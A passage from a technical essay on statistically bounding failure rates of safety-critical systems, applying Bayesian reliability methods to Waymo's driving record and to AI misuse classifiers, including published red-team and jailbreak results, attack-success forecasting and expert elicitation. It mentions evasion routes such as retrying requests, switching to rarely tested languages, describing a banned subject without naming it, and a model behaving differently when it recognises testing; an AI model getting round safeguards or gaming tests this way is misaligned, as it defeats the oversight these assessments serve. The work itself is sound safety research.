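The manufacturer then starts adding ten vehicles a month. After t months it has 5 + 10t vehicles, which have together run for about 5t + 5t² vehicle-months since the expansion began. That total reaches 600 after about ten and a half months. The horizon falls slightly further, to about ten months, before the larger fleet's safe operation starts to extend it. If ten months is too short, the manufacturer can add three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, which keeps the horizon from dropping below 15.4 months.

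A single mishap ends this process, because it proves the system has a fault and reduces the posterior value of α to zero. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a mishap would be alarming anyway, but they accept that the method stops being suitable once the fleet is so large that even acceptably safe cars are bound to have some accidents.

They also doubt that anyone could justify a high α for a complex system that relies on machine learning. Such a system might still have a high probability of meeting a very low target failure rate, and over a short period this is almost as good as being faultless. For example, a system that meets a target of 0.0001 failures per demand has at most a 1% chance of failing in a hundred demands.

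The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same and that future demands resemble past ones. Records from a fleet that has only driven in summer can't support a prediction about winter, and one test car can't sample every region where its successors will drive. Frequent updates break the first assumption, unless the developer can show that they don't make the system less safe.

### Waymo's miles and a limited release of an AI model

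Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of the 275 million Kalra and Paddock asked for. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 50 million of these miles came in the last three months of that period, and Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

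With no deaths, the total would give 94.8% classical confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers were in 2013. But a Tucson news report, *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, describes a death in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell, and an oncoming car then hit the rider and drove off.

If an assessor counts this as a failure, and there were no other deaths, the confidence falls to 79%. Getting back to 95% would take about 435 million miles in total. At 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would reach that total in about April 2027 if nobody else died. Assessors need to decide which deaths count before they look at the record, or they could choose the rule that gives the answer they want.

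These figures combine miles from several cities into one record. By the end of 2025, the cars had driven 68.6 million miles in Phoenix and 53.5 million in San Francisco. The Phoenix total is close to the 69 million miles driven by version A in Zhao and colleagues' example. If one unchanged version had driven all the Phoenix miles without a death, and θ were 0.9, a new city would need about 19 million miles of its own with φ at 0.99, and about 177 million with φ at 0.8.

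A φ of 0.99 would be hard to defend for every new city. Clubic reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, but 4% more in Austin. Most crashes kill nobody, so the study doesn't directly compare death rates, but it suggests that good results in one city may not carry over to another.

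The fleet also changes. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start carrying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas. In May, according to the Tucson report, the company paused freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. An assessor would have to split the miles by vehicle version and road type, then justify a φ for each change.

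An AI developer faces similar problems. Suppose it releases a new model to a few hundred vetted organisations in 2026 and plans to open it to the public if the classifier guarding the model has no recorded failures. The table compares this release with Waymo's record.

| Condition | Waymo's combined miles | AI model with vetted users |
|---|---|---|
| The system stays the same | Not met, because the fleet changes | Met only if the developer freezes the model and its safeguards |
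| Future demands resemble past ones | Plausible within one city, doubtful for a new one | Not met once the public has access |
| Someone notices every failure | Close to met for deaths, because operators must report crashes to the federal regulator | Doubtful, because successful misuse can stay hidden |
| Demands are independent | A fair approximation for rare deaths | Doubtful, because one user can retry the same request |

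The vetting causes the biggest difficulty because it keeps out the people most likely to attack the classifier. Unlike a stress test, a vetted release tries the classifier in easier conditions than it will face once the model is open to the public. A clean record with vetted users is therefore weak evidence about public use, even if it includes thousands of dangerous requests.

A developer that can accept more risk could instead give access to a random tenth of applicants, whose requests should resemble those of the public. If full release would bring five thousand dangerous requests a year, this group would send the first hundred in about ten weeks. Suppose the classifier blocks them all, and the assessor was already 90% confident that it met a target of 0.0001. The worst-case chance of no failures in the next 155 dangerous requests is then 95%. These would take about sixteen weeks to arrive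 at a tenth of full traffic, but only eleven days at full traffic.

More clean requests extend the horizon by smaller and smaller amounts. The horizon reaches about 385 requests after a thousand clean ones and 475 after five thousand. It can never exceed 512, or about 37 days of public use, because the assessor has stated no belief about pfds below 0.0001. To extend it further, the developer would need evidence for a stricter target. Bishop and colleagues expect manufacturers of self-driving cars to get this evidence from simulation and verification that continue while the cars are in service.

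## Red-team results: what deliberate attacks can show

Red-teaming can test a classifier under harder conditions than a release to vetted users does, and it produces data much faster. But it is hard to decide what population of requests the testers' requests are a sample of.

### Published figures for one safeguard

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published red-team results for several versions of its constitutional classifiers, which block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single attack method that gets detailed answers to a whole list of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers a prototype and a public demonstration. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the older design with its successors, and Anthropic's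 *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the totals for the newest version.

| What testers attacked | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 testers, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demonstration | 339 testers, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chat interactions | 4 testers passed all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak |
| Older design, tested again | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, 4 of which answered every question |
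| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities, 1 of which answered every question |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 queries | 5 high-risk vulnerabilities, none of which answered every question |
| Newest version | 1,700 hours, 198,000 queries | 1 high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found one in 198,000 queries to the newest version of the classifier, or about 0.000005 per query. If this rate were a pfd, it would be one-twentieth of a 0.0001 target.

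That reading is wrong because the figure divides the number of attack methods by the number of queries. A tester may send thousands of queries while developing one method. Once the method works, the tester and anyone who copies it can reuse it, and the classifier may then fail on most of their requests.

Testers also choose requests that they expect to succeed, and they learn from the ones that fail. In the demonstration, the chance of success clearly wasn't constant. Nobody passed all eight levels during the first five days, and four people did in the last two. If each of those successes had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, all four would have fallen in the last two about once in 150 demonstrations. Learning may not be the whole explanation, since the levels took time to work through and Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day.

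Red-team results also depend on the testers' skill. Testers in the paid bounty programme found no universal jailbreak (an attack that gets every question answered) for the two-stage classifier. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using substantial effort and automated tools.

Some test conditions made attacks easier than they would be in real use. Anthropic points out that an automated grader told participants in the demonstration whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week, although in real use it could investigate suspicious users and patch weaknesses. Leaving them unchanged was right for measurement, because a patch midway would have mixed results from two systems.

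Depending on how a red-team test defines success, its results can leave out partly successful attacks and unsuccessful participants. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that the prototype test had aimed only at universal jailbreaks, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would also reveal a concerning gap. In the demonstration, Anthropic reports 339 participants, which is also the number of people who passed the first level, so the total appears to leave out people who tried and never passed a level.

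Even comparisons between versions are uncertain. Red-teamers found less than half as many vulnerabilities per query in the exchange classifier as in the older design. But if the two were equally vulnerable and every query were independent, red-teamers would still find two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

### Attempts, attackers and campaigns

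A red-team result can describe three failure probabilities. The probability per attempt is the chance that a single request gets through. The probability per attacker is the chance that one person gets through at least once in all their attempts. The probability per campaign is the chance that anyone succeeds in a connected effort, whether by one person or by a team that shares what it learns.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

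1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If each attack attempt independently has a 0.001 probability of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 5,000. A classifier can therefore meet a bound of 0.001 per attempt and still probably fail against an attacker whose script sends a thousand requests.

The calculation goes wrong if attackers' chances of success differ. Suppose 1% of attackers have a method that works one time in ten, and the rest have no chance. The average success rate per attempt is 0.001, but after 1,000 attempts each, only 1% of attackers have succeeded. Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who improves with practice has a better chance on the thousandth attempt than on the first. The same average rate per attempt can occur in all of these cases.

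One of the 339 participants in Anthropic's demonstration, or 0.3%, found a universal jailbreak. If a thousand people with the same skill and time worked separately, the chance that at least one would find a universal jailbreak is about 95%. If that person published the method, the other 999 could use it too.

Time is another way to measure resistance. The four attacks that got the older design to answer every question took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' estimates, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These figures include only testers who succeeded. They would leave out somebody who gave up after 200 hours, so they can make a safeguard look easier to break than it is. One success is also too few to establish a typical time for the exchange classifier.

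### How much a clean test set can prove

Many red-team tests use a fixed list of prompts instead of human testers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean result on such a list should change an assessor's beliefs. Kaur compares a model with an unacceptable rate of harmful outputs to one with half that rate, and measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more likely the better model is to produce a clean result.

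This is the factor [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ from the CBI formula, with the target ε set to half the required bound p. The table applies it to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful prompts.

| Harm rate of the worse model | Factor by which 520 clean prompts raise the odds on the better model | Chance that the worse model passes anyway | Clean prompts needed to raise the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
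| 1 in 100 | 13.7 | 0.5% | 457 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 | 59% | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 95% | about 46,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.003 | 99.5% | about 460,000 |

AdvBench is easily large enough to test for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but almost useless for those that occur once in ten thousand. Kaur derives a limit on such testing by assuming that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent prompts. If the worse model's harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, the odds on the better model can't double even if none of those prompts produces a harm. A tenfold increase in the odds requires a rate of at least 4.6 in 100,000.

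Kaur argues that if a harm's rate is below the limit, a developer should stop enlarging the test set and look for other evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates for the most serious ones. The limit also depends on the scoring rule. A judge that counts borderline answers as harmful raises the measured rate, which makes testing easier, but the claim is then about a broader kind of failure.

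Kaur also finds that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single harmful output. For 520 prompts, this happens when the worse model's rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 100, for example, the worse model would produce about five harmful outputs and the better one two or three, so seeing only one also favours the better model, but less strongly than seeing none.

Kaur then audited eight widely used test suites. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a suite needs 298 prompts to keep the worse model's chance of a clean result below 5%, and six of the eight have that many. At 1 in 1,000, it needs about 2,995, which is also the classical requirement for a bound of 0.001, but the largest suite has 2,100. Showing that one model is better than another is harder still. If two models have harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference.

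These figures describe the size of the suites, not their quality, because Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each. The suites also measure different things. One tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests, and another consists of multiple-choice questions.

The prompts in a suite are also rarely independent, because writers often produce many versions from one template. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey sampling. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones. An assessor who can't estimate the correlation could instead account for this uncertainty in the prior, as in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*.

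### What a failed campaign proves

Human testers adapt, so Kaur treats a whole campaign as a single trial. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against a bad safeguard, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a good one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the safeguard is good rise by a factor of

(1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)

With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, the factor is 9. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the testers also break good safeguards 90% of the time, the factor is 1, and their failure on one occasion provides no evidence. However high its success rate, a campaign is therefore informative only if it succeeds more often against bad safeguards than against good ones.

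Kaur warns against counting the prompts inside a campaign as separate trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires a different person who knows nothing about the first attempt. The 695,000 queries sent to Anthropic's older design exceed Kaur's limit of 100,000, but they contain far fewer than 695,000 independent trials.

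The values 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrative, and real values are hard to get. Kaur recommends estimating q₁ by running the same campaign against a model known to be unsafe. A developer could use an old classifier with a known weakness. Estimating q₀ requires a safeguard already known to be good, which a developer is unlikely to have. If an assessor can defend only an upper limit for q₀, using that limit gives a cautious answer.

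If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, a campaign that does well against the known unsafe model might have much less chance of exposing the model under test. Failing to expose it would then be weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

### When testers and users send different requests

Kaur compared the test prompts in AdvBench and a second list, HarmBench, with 9,089 questions from real users. The prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. Most users aren't attackers, so this comparison doesn't show whether the lists resemble real attacks. Kaur couldn't find a large public collection of real attacks for that comparison.

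A clean result for one mix of demands can't bound the pfd for a different mix without an assumption that links the two. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2016) link them by dividing demands into classes and assuming that each class has the same pfd in testing and in use, and that only the mix of classes changes.

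If the tests contain the same mix of attack classes as real demands, N tests without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/N on the failure probability, with 95% classical confidence. If the mixes differ, the assessor divides each class's share of real demands by its share of the tests and multiplies the bound by the largest ratio. This covers the worst case, in which all the undetected failures lie in the class most underrepresented in the tests.

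In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, and one class gets only six. If real demands have the same mix, the bound is 0.001. If the neglected class makes up 10.2% of real demands instead of 0.2%, the bound rises by a factor of 51 to about 0.051. This figure is a cautious approximation, and an exact calculation gives 0.040. Adding 300 tests to the neglected class in advance would have limited the bound to about 0.0022, and adding 300 to every class would have kept it at 0.001.

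Testing rare classes more heavily often requires few extra tests. For a system with 50 very rare classes, Bishop and Povyakalo suggest at least five tests of each. Five tests per class add no more than 250 to the 4,600 needed for 99% confidence in a bound of 0.001, and they protect the result if some of those classes are slightly more common than expected.

The same method can turn a red-team result into a bound for real use. Suppose testers send a classifier 2,400 dangerous requests in English and 600 in Welsh, and it blocks them all. If 2% of real dangerous requests are in Welsh, the bound is about 0.0012. Testing Welsh so heavily hardly weakens the result, because it leaves plenty of tests in English. But if attackers all switch to Welsh because they believe it works better, the bound rises to 0.005.

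Attackers can deliberately choose the class of request that a safeguard handles worst, which doesn't happen in reactor accidents. A cautious assessor should therefore allow for the possibility that every attack comes from the same class. Each class then needs about 3,000 tests without a failure to give 95% confidence that its failure probability is at most 0.001, so ten classes need about 30,000. If attackers find a class that nobody tested, the method gives no useful bound. Within each class, the test requests must still resemble the ones that attackers will send.

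### Forecasting from a small sample

Some researchers try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a prompt that it refuses a hundred times may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each prompt in a small sample, then predicts the highest chance among a much larger number of prompts.

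The forecasting method converts each prompt's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores. It fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to find a score that high, then extends the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts therefore multiplies −log p by the same fraction. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000, each tenfold increase shrinks the exponent by a quarter. The forecast for the highest probability among 100,000 prompts is then about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400.

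For the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to the whole sample. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the simpler one.

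To save computing time, the experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. A smaller experiment sampled whole answers and checked them for a key word. Forecasts of the highest probability in that experiment were wrong by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, gives reasons to expect this for many distributions, but only in the far tail, which ten scores from a small sample may not reach. Jones and colleagues also assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which means that attackers don't adapt. Their experiments extrapolated at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample.

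Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, study an attacker who keeps trying the same request. In their method, called SABER, each harmful request has its own chance of succeeding per attempt. They assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, the family that includes the uniform and Jeffreys priors. If a share s of the requests succeeds at least once within n attempts, the predicted share for a larger number N is

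1 − (1 − s)(n/N)ᵃ

where a is a parameter of the Beta distribution that they estimate from the results.

Suppose half the requests succeed within 100 attempts and a is 0.3. The formula predicts that 75% will succeed within 1,000 attempts, compared with 99.9% if every request had the same chance per attempt. SABER's figure is lower because the easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones. If the chance per attempt follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 0.001 and a is 0.4, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 39%, compared with 63% if every request had a 0.001 chance per attempt.

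Feng and colleagues tested 159 harmful requests in all twelve combinations of three automated attack methods, two language models and two automated judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share of requests that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a calculation that treats each request's observed success rate as exact. (Their introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results average 1.66.) One attack method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts can be misleading.

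These small errors come from models that were easy to break. In every combination, at least 72% of the requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts. If none of the test attempts had succeeded, the best-fitting Beta distribution would have put every request's chance of success at zero, and the forecast would have been zero for any number of attempts. The method also assumes that attempts are independent, so it leaves out attackers who learn from earlier attempts. Nine of the twelve forecasts were too low.

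Both methods assume a particular shape for the part of the distribution that the testers haven't seen. CBI was designed to avoid this kind of assumption, so an assessor shouldn't treat either forecast as a conservative bound. The forecasts are more useful as warnings, because if one predicts failures at the scale of real use, the developer has a reason to act before any occur.

### Using red-team results in a safety claim

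An assessor can use red-team results as direct data if they define attacks as a separate class of demand. In Anthropic's demonstration, each participant could count as one demand, with a failure if the participant found a universal jailbreak. One failure in 339 demands gives 95% classical confidence that the success rate is no more than 1.4% among attackers who have similar skills, spend about 11 hours each and have an automated grader to help them. The bound assumes that participants worked independently.

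To support a claim like this, the developer has to record how it recruited the testers, what tools and access they had, how long each one worked, which version they attacked and what counted as success. The record must include everyone who tried, even those who gave up at once. Published reports rarely contain this much detail. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading AI models and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. None of the nine gave the information needed to judge whether the results were independent.

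The bound for attackers should stay separate from the bound for ordinary use until the assessor can estimate how often each kind of demand will occur. A red-team exercise can't provide that estimate, because the developer decided how many attackers to invite.

Red-team results can also raise or lower the prior confidence θ. Suppose an engineer is 50% confident that a classifier meets its target, and a campaign with Kaur's illustrative values of 0.9 and 0.1 fails. If every classifier that misses the target is very weak, the engineer's confidence rises to 90%. But a classifier that narrowly misses its target may resist the campaign as well as one that meets it. If it does, and the engineer assigns 30% to a narrow miss and 20% to a very weak classifier, their confidence rises only to 61%. Campaigns are good at ruling out very weak safeguards but poor at detecting ones slightly worse than their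 target.

For this use, the developer should record how often the same campaign succeeds against safeguards of known quality, and how the assessor divided their doubt before the test. The developer should also record whether the engineer had already seen the red-team results when they stated their 50%. If so, updating on those results would count them twice.

An assessor can also use red-teaming to check the assumptions behind a claim. Sending the same request many times can show whether failures cluster, and trying unfamiliar kinds of request can show whether the list of demand classes is complete. A single successful attack can show that an assumption is wrong, even though it doesn't provide a failure rate. For example, if a claim treats all Welsh requests as one class and testers find that the classifier blocks formal Welsh but not slang, the assessor has to divide the class and recalculate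 the bound. Before testing, the developer should write down the assumption and the result that would contradict it, and afterwards record what changed.

Anthropic's review of its own demonstration tested the assumption of a perfect oracle. The automated grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall, and about 10% for one question. Anthropic estimated that a better grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. This made little difference to the contest, because most participants ran the grader again. But 0.26% is more than twice a required bound of 0.001 (0.1%), so a developer who wanted to support that bound per submission would first need a more accurate grader.

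## Expert judgement: where the prior comes from and how reliable it is

A failed red-team campaign can raise an engineer's confidence that a target is met from 50% to 61%, but the engineer still needs a reason for the original 50%. Experts need to supply only a few numbers for CBI, and each one needs its own evidence.

| Number | What the expert states | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
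| Target ε | The pfd the developers aimed for | Safety requirements for the whole system, divided among its parts |
| Prior confidence θ | The probability that the system meets ε | Independent tests, robustness analyses, the quality of development, comparable systems |
| Floor p_l | The smallest pfd that is possible | Earlier errors by the same classifier, errors by the best comparable ones |
| Confidence φ after a change | The probability that the new version is no worse | How often similar changes have made systems worse |
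| Probability α of no faults | The probability that the pfd is exactly zero | A simple design, formal verification, the record of earlier products |

The target is the easiest to justify because it is a decision rather than a belief. Salako and Muhammad describe how engineers derive each component's target from the safety requirement for the whole system. Whether the component meets that target is a matter of judgement, and Salako and Muhammad accept that the same evidence can support several values of θ. One way to elicit a value is to describe possible failures to experts and ask how much each failure would surprise them.

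Evidence for the floor comes from theory as well as from the record of imperfect pedestrian detectors. Researchers can estimate the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on a given mix of inputs. A chemistry student and a poisoner may send exactly the same words, so a classifier that allows the student's request will sometimes allow the poisoner's. An expert who can't rule out smaller values should lower the floor, to zero if necessary.

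### One point instead of a curve

An expert who says "I am 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001" is judging only whether the system meets its target, and can base that judgement on how many earlier systems met theirs. A complete prior requires a separate judgement about every possible pfd, and the expert has never thought about most of them. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) point out in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* that medical statisticians often have extensive data to guide a prior, while software engineers usually have very little.

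Claims about the extreme tail are even harder to test, because there are so few comparable products. If 29 in a row met their targets, we would have 95% classical confidence that the process succeeds at least 90% of the time. At the same confidence level, supporting a success rate of 99% would take 299 products, and 99.9% would take 2,995. Nobody has seen that many comparable systems, though an engineer with a long career might have seen 29.

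### How formal elicitation works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem in NUREG-1150, its study of severe accident risks at five American nuclear plants. *Expert opinion in risk analysis* explains that some of the physical processes involved were too rare or too severe to settle by experiment, so specialists' beliefs were the best available information.

According to *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems*, the study's first attempt relied mainly on in-house experts and members of the project team, and peer reviewers strongly criticised it. The second attempt used about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, who supplied about 1,000 probability distributions. Analysts trained the experts to judge probabilities, helped them break hard questions into parts, interviewed them individually and documented the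 results. Reviewers liked this version much better. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* calls the formal process one of the study's major contributions.

The NRC's current guide is Xing and Morrow (2024), in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, summarise its ten steps. For a request classifier's θ, an elicitation that followed them might look like this:

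1. The sponsor defines the question: does version 5 miss at most 1 in 10,000 dangerous requests from the public?
2. The sponsor chooses a panel with a range of views and asks each member to disclose conflicts of interest.
3. The project team writes a plan.
4. The team gives every expert the same evidence, such as design documents and the records of earlier classifiers. It holds back the operational log that CBI will use later, so that nobody counts the log twice.
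5. The experts discuss the question and remove ambiguities, for example about whether a half-useful answer counts as a failure.
6. The team trains the experts in probability and runs a trial.
7. The experts evaluate the evidence, challenge each other and state their judgements.
8. The panel combines the judgements in a way that represents the spread of informed opinion.
9. The team documents everything, including the limitations, and the sponsor's technical staff review it.
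10. Throughout the other nine steps, one or more independent reviewers watch for bias.

The guide asks experts to give their own views, not their employers'. This is difficult for an AI developer because its own engineers know the classifier best but also benefit if it is released. A panel of only those engineers would repeat the mistake of the first NUREG-1150 elicitation.

Formal elicitation doesn't have to be a large project. Coles and colleagues applied the guide to a workshop that lasted two and a half hours, with four NRC specialists in human reliability and two risk experts from industry. But its aim was to gather practical knowledge about how long plant operators take to respond to events, not probabilities. There was also no money for the independent review in the tenth step.

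Combining the judgements can hide a disagreement that the decision-maker needs to know about. If three experts put θ at 95%, 90% and 30%, the average is 72%, which none of them believes. It is more useful to report all three and find out what the sceptic has noticed.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test whose probabilities deserve trust, which training and discussion don't show. The analyst mixes the real questions with others to which only the analyst knows the answers. For each question, the expert gives three values. From lowest to highest, these are the values that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

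Over many questions, about 90% of the answers will fall between a well-calibrated expert's lowest and highest values, split evenly around the middle one. The accuracy score is the probability, calculated with a statistical test, that such an expert would do at least as badly by chance as the expert being scored.

Suppose two engineers each estimate a lowest, middle and highest value for ten questions about how many test attacks got past older classifiers. For the first engineer, one true answer falls below the lowest value, four fall between the lowest and the middle, and five fall between the middle and the highest, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.68. For the second engineer, three true answers fall below the lowest value, two between the lowest and the middle, two between the middle and the highest, and three above the highest. The second engineer's score is only about 0.002 because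 six of the ten true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only one.

An expert could get a good accuracy score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow the ranges are. He multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight in the panel's combined answer, and can set the weight to zero for anyone whose accuracy score is too low.

Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. In an experiment by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but about 43% of the answers fell outside, instead of the expected 2%. Practice with feedback roughly halved the misses. Professionals have the same problem. Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 elicitation studies and found that about 70% of the 320 experts had accuracy scores below 0.05.

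These tests concern ranges for quantities, but an analyst can also check probabilities of single events, such as θ. If only 70% of an engineer's "90% confident" statements are true, the assessor could use a θ of 0.7. For the safeguard with a target of 0.0001 and a bound of 0.001, this raises the requirement from 830 failure-free demands to about 2,330. But it takes many statements to detect overconfidence, because an engineer who is right 90% of the time will still get three or more out of ten wrong about 7% of the time.

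The questions with known answers also have to resemble the real one. Someone who accurately predicts the results of last year's attacks may have no special insight into attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Can earlier products show that a system has no faults?

In the earlier calculation of the expected pfd, a long clean record eventually made even a small α, the probability of no faults, grow towards certainty. Zhao and colleagues' 2015 paper asks how confident the expert can become in faultlessness itself, and this question has a different worst-case prior. Besides α, the expert states a probability x that the pfd is above some value y. After n demands without a failure, the worst-case confidence that the system has no faults is

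α / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ]

With α at 0.9, x at 0.05 and y at 0.001, confidence rises from 90% to 92.9% after 1,000 demands and reaches its limit of 94.7% after 100,000. By then the record has ruled out a pfd above 0.001. But the worst-case prior puts the remaining 5% of belief just above zero, and no record can distinguish a system that fails once in a trillion demands from a faultless one.

Zhao and colleagues also tried excluding priors that no sensible expert would hold. An expert might give a 50% chance that the pfd is exactly zero, but would be unlikely to give a 20% chance that it is exactly 0.1234. When they allowed only smooth, single-peaked priors from the beta family, confidence in the same example reached 99.3% after 10,000 demands. They use the beta family only as an illustration, because choosing it reintroduces an assumption about the prior's shape that the expert never stated.

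So the belief in faultlessness has to come mostly from outside the system's own record. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) uses the record of earlier products from the same development process. In its simplest model, an unknown share of the products have no faults and the rest all have a pfd of 0.001. The expert starts out 95% confident that at least 90% of products are faultless, and 90% confident that at least 99% are.

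| Earlier products, none of which failed | Demands on each | Remaining doubt that at least 90% are faultless |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

Running each product a hundred times longer makes no visible difference, because 10,000 demands already expose almost every product with a pfd of 0.001. Adding products helps much more, because each one is a new test of the process. But this depends on faulty products failing fairly often. If their pfd is one in a million, fifty products with 10,000 failure-free demands each reduce the doubt only to 4.8%.

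The full model drops the assumption that all faulty products have the same pfd. The expert instead states beliefs about R, the probability that a product has faults but passes all its demands. If the expert makes only one statement about the share of faultless products and one about R, failure-free records make the conclusion worse. In one example, ten products that never failed raise the doubt from 5% to 5.7%. This happens because the worst-case prior includes a process that makes slightly too few faultless products but never makes an unreliable one, and the failure-free records fit that process best.

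The expert can prevent this by making a second statement about the share of faultless products and setting an upper limit on R. Zhao and colleagues imagine a plant operator and a regulator negotiating over these numbers. With fifty earlier products and an upper limit on R just below 1%, the operator has a doubt of about 0.05% and the more cautious regulator 0.12%. If the regulator thinks R could be as high as 9.8%, considering the fifty products raises the regulator's doubt from 10% to 11%. Zhao and colleagues admit that experts would find it hard to justify beliefs about R. They also expect most companies to have far fewer than fifty suitable products.

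Someone also has to decide which products are similar enough to count. The best case is a product line that one team built with the same tools and similar budgets and deadlines. Counting everything that follows an industry standard gives a larger sample, but it may mix good teams with bad ones. Even if we knew that 90% of a team's products were faultless, there would still be a 10% chance that the next one had a fault.

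### Why a learned classifier can rarely claim it

A claim of faultlessness depends on a simple design, which a learned classifier doesn't have. Salako and Muhammad expect some error to remain because the classifier only approximates an unknown rule, which it learns from a limited number of examples, so they argue for an error floor above zero. An assessor who accepts such a floor also accepts that α is zero.

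Earlier products don't help either. Published counts for four versions of Anthropic's classifiers show at least one high-risk vulnerability in each. This is good evidence about the process, but it suggests the next version will have faults too.

A simple second safeguard might seem to get round this. Zhao and colleagues describe a result by Littlewood and John Rushby for a two-channel system that fails only if both channels fail. The system's pfd is at most the first channel's pfd times the probability that the second has any faults, provided that, given those two numbers, the first channel's failure is independent of whether the second is faulty. If a classifier has a pfd of 0.001 and a simple second check has a 10% chance of being faulty, the bound is 0.0001.

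For a reactor, the second channel might be a rule that shuts the plant down when pressure passes a fixed limit. A comparable rule for language is hard to find. Even with no programming errors, a filter that blocks a list of pathogen names would fail whenever an attacker described the pathogen without naming it.

### What if the safety claim is wrong?

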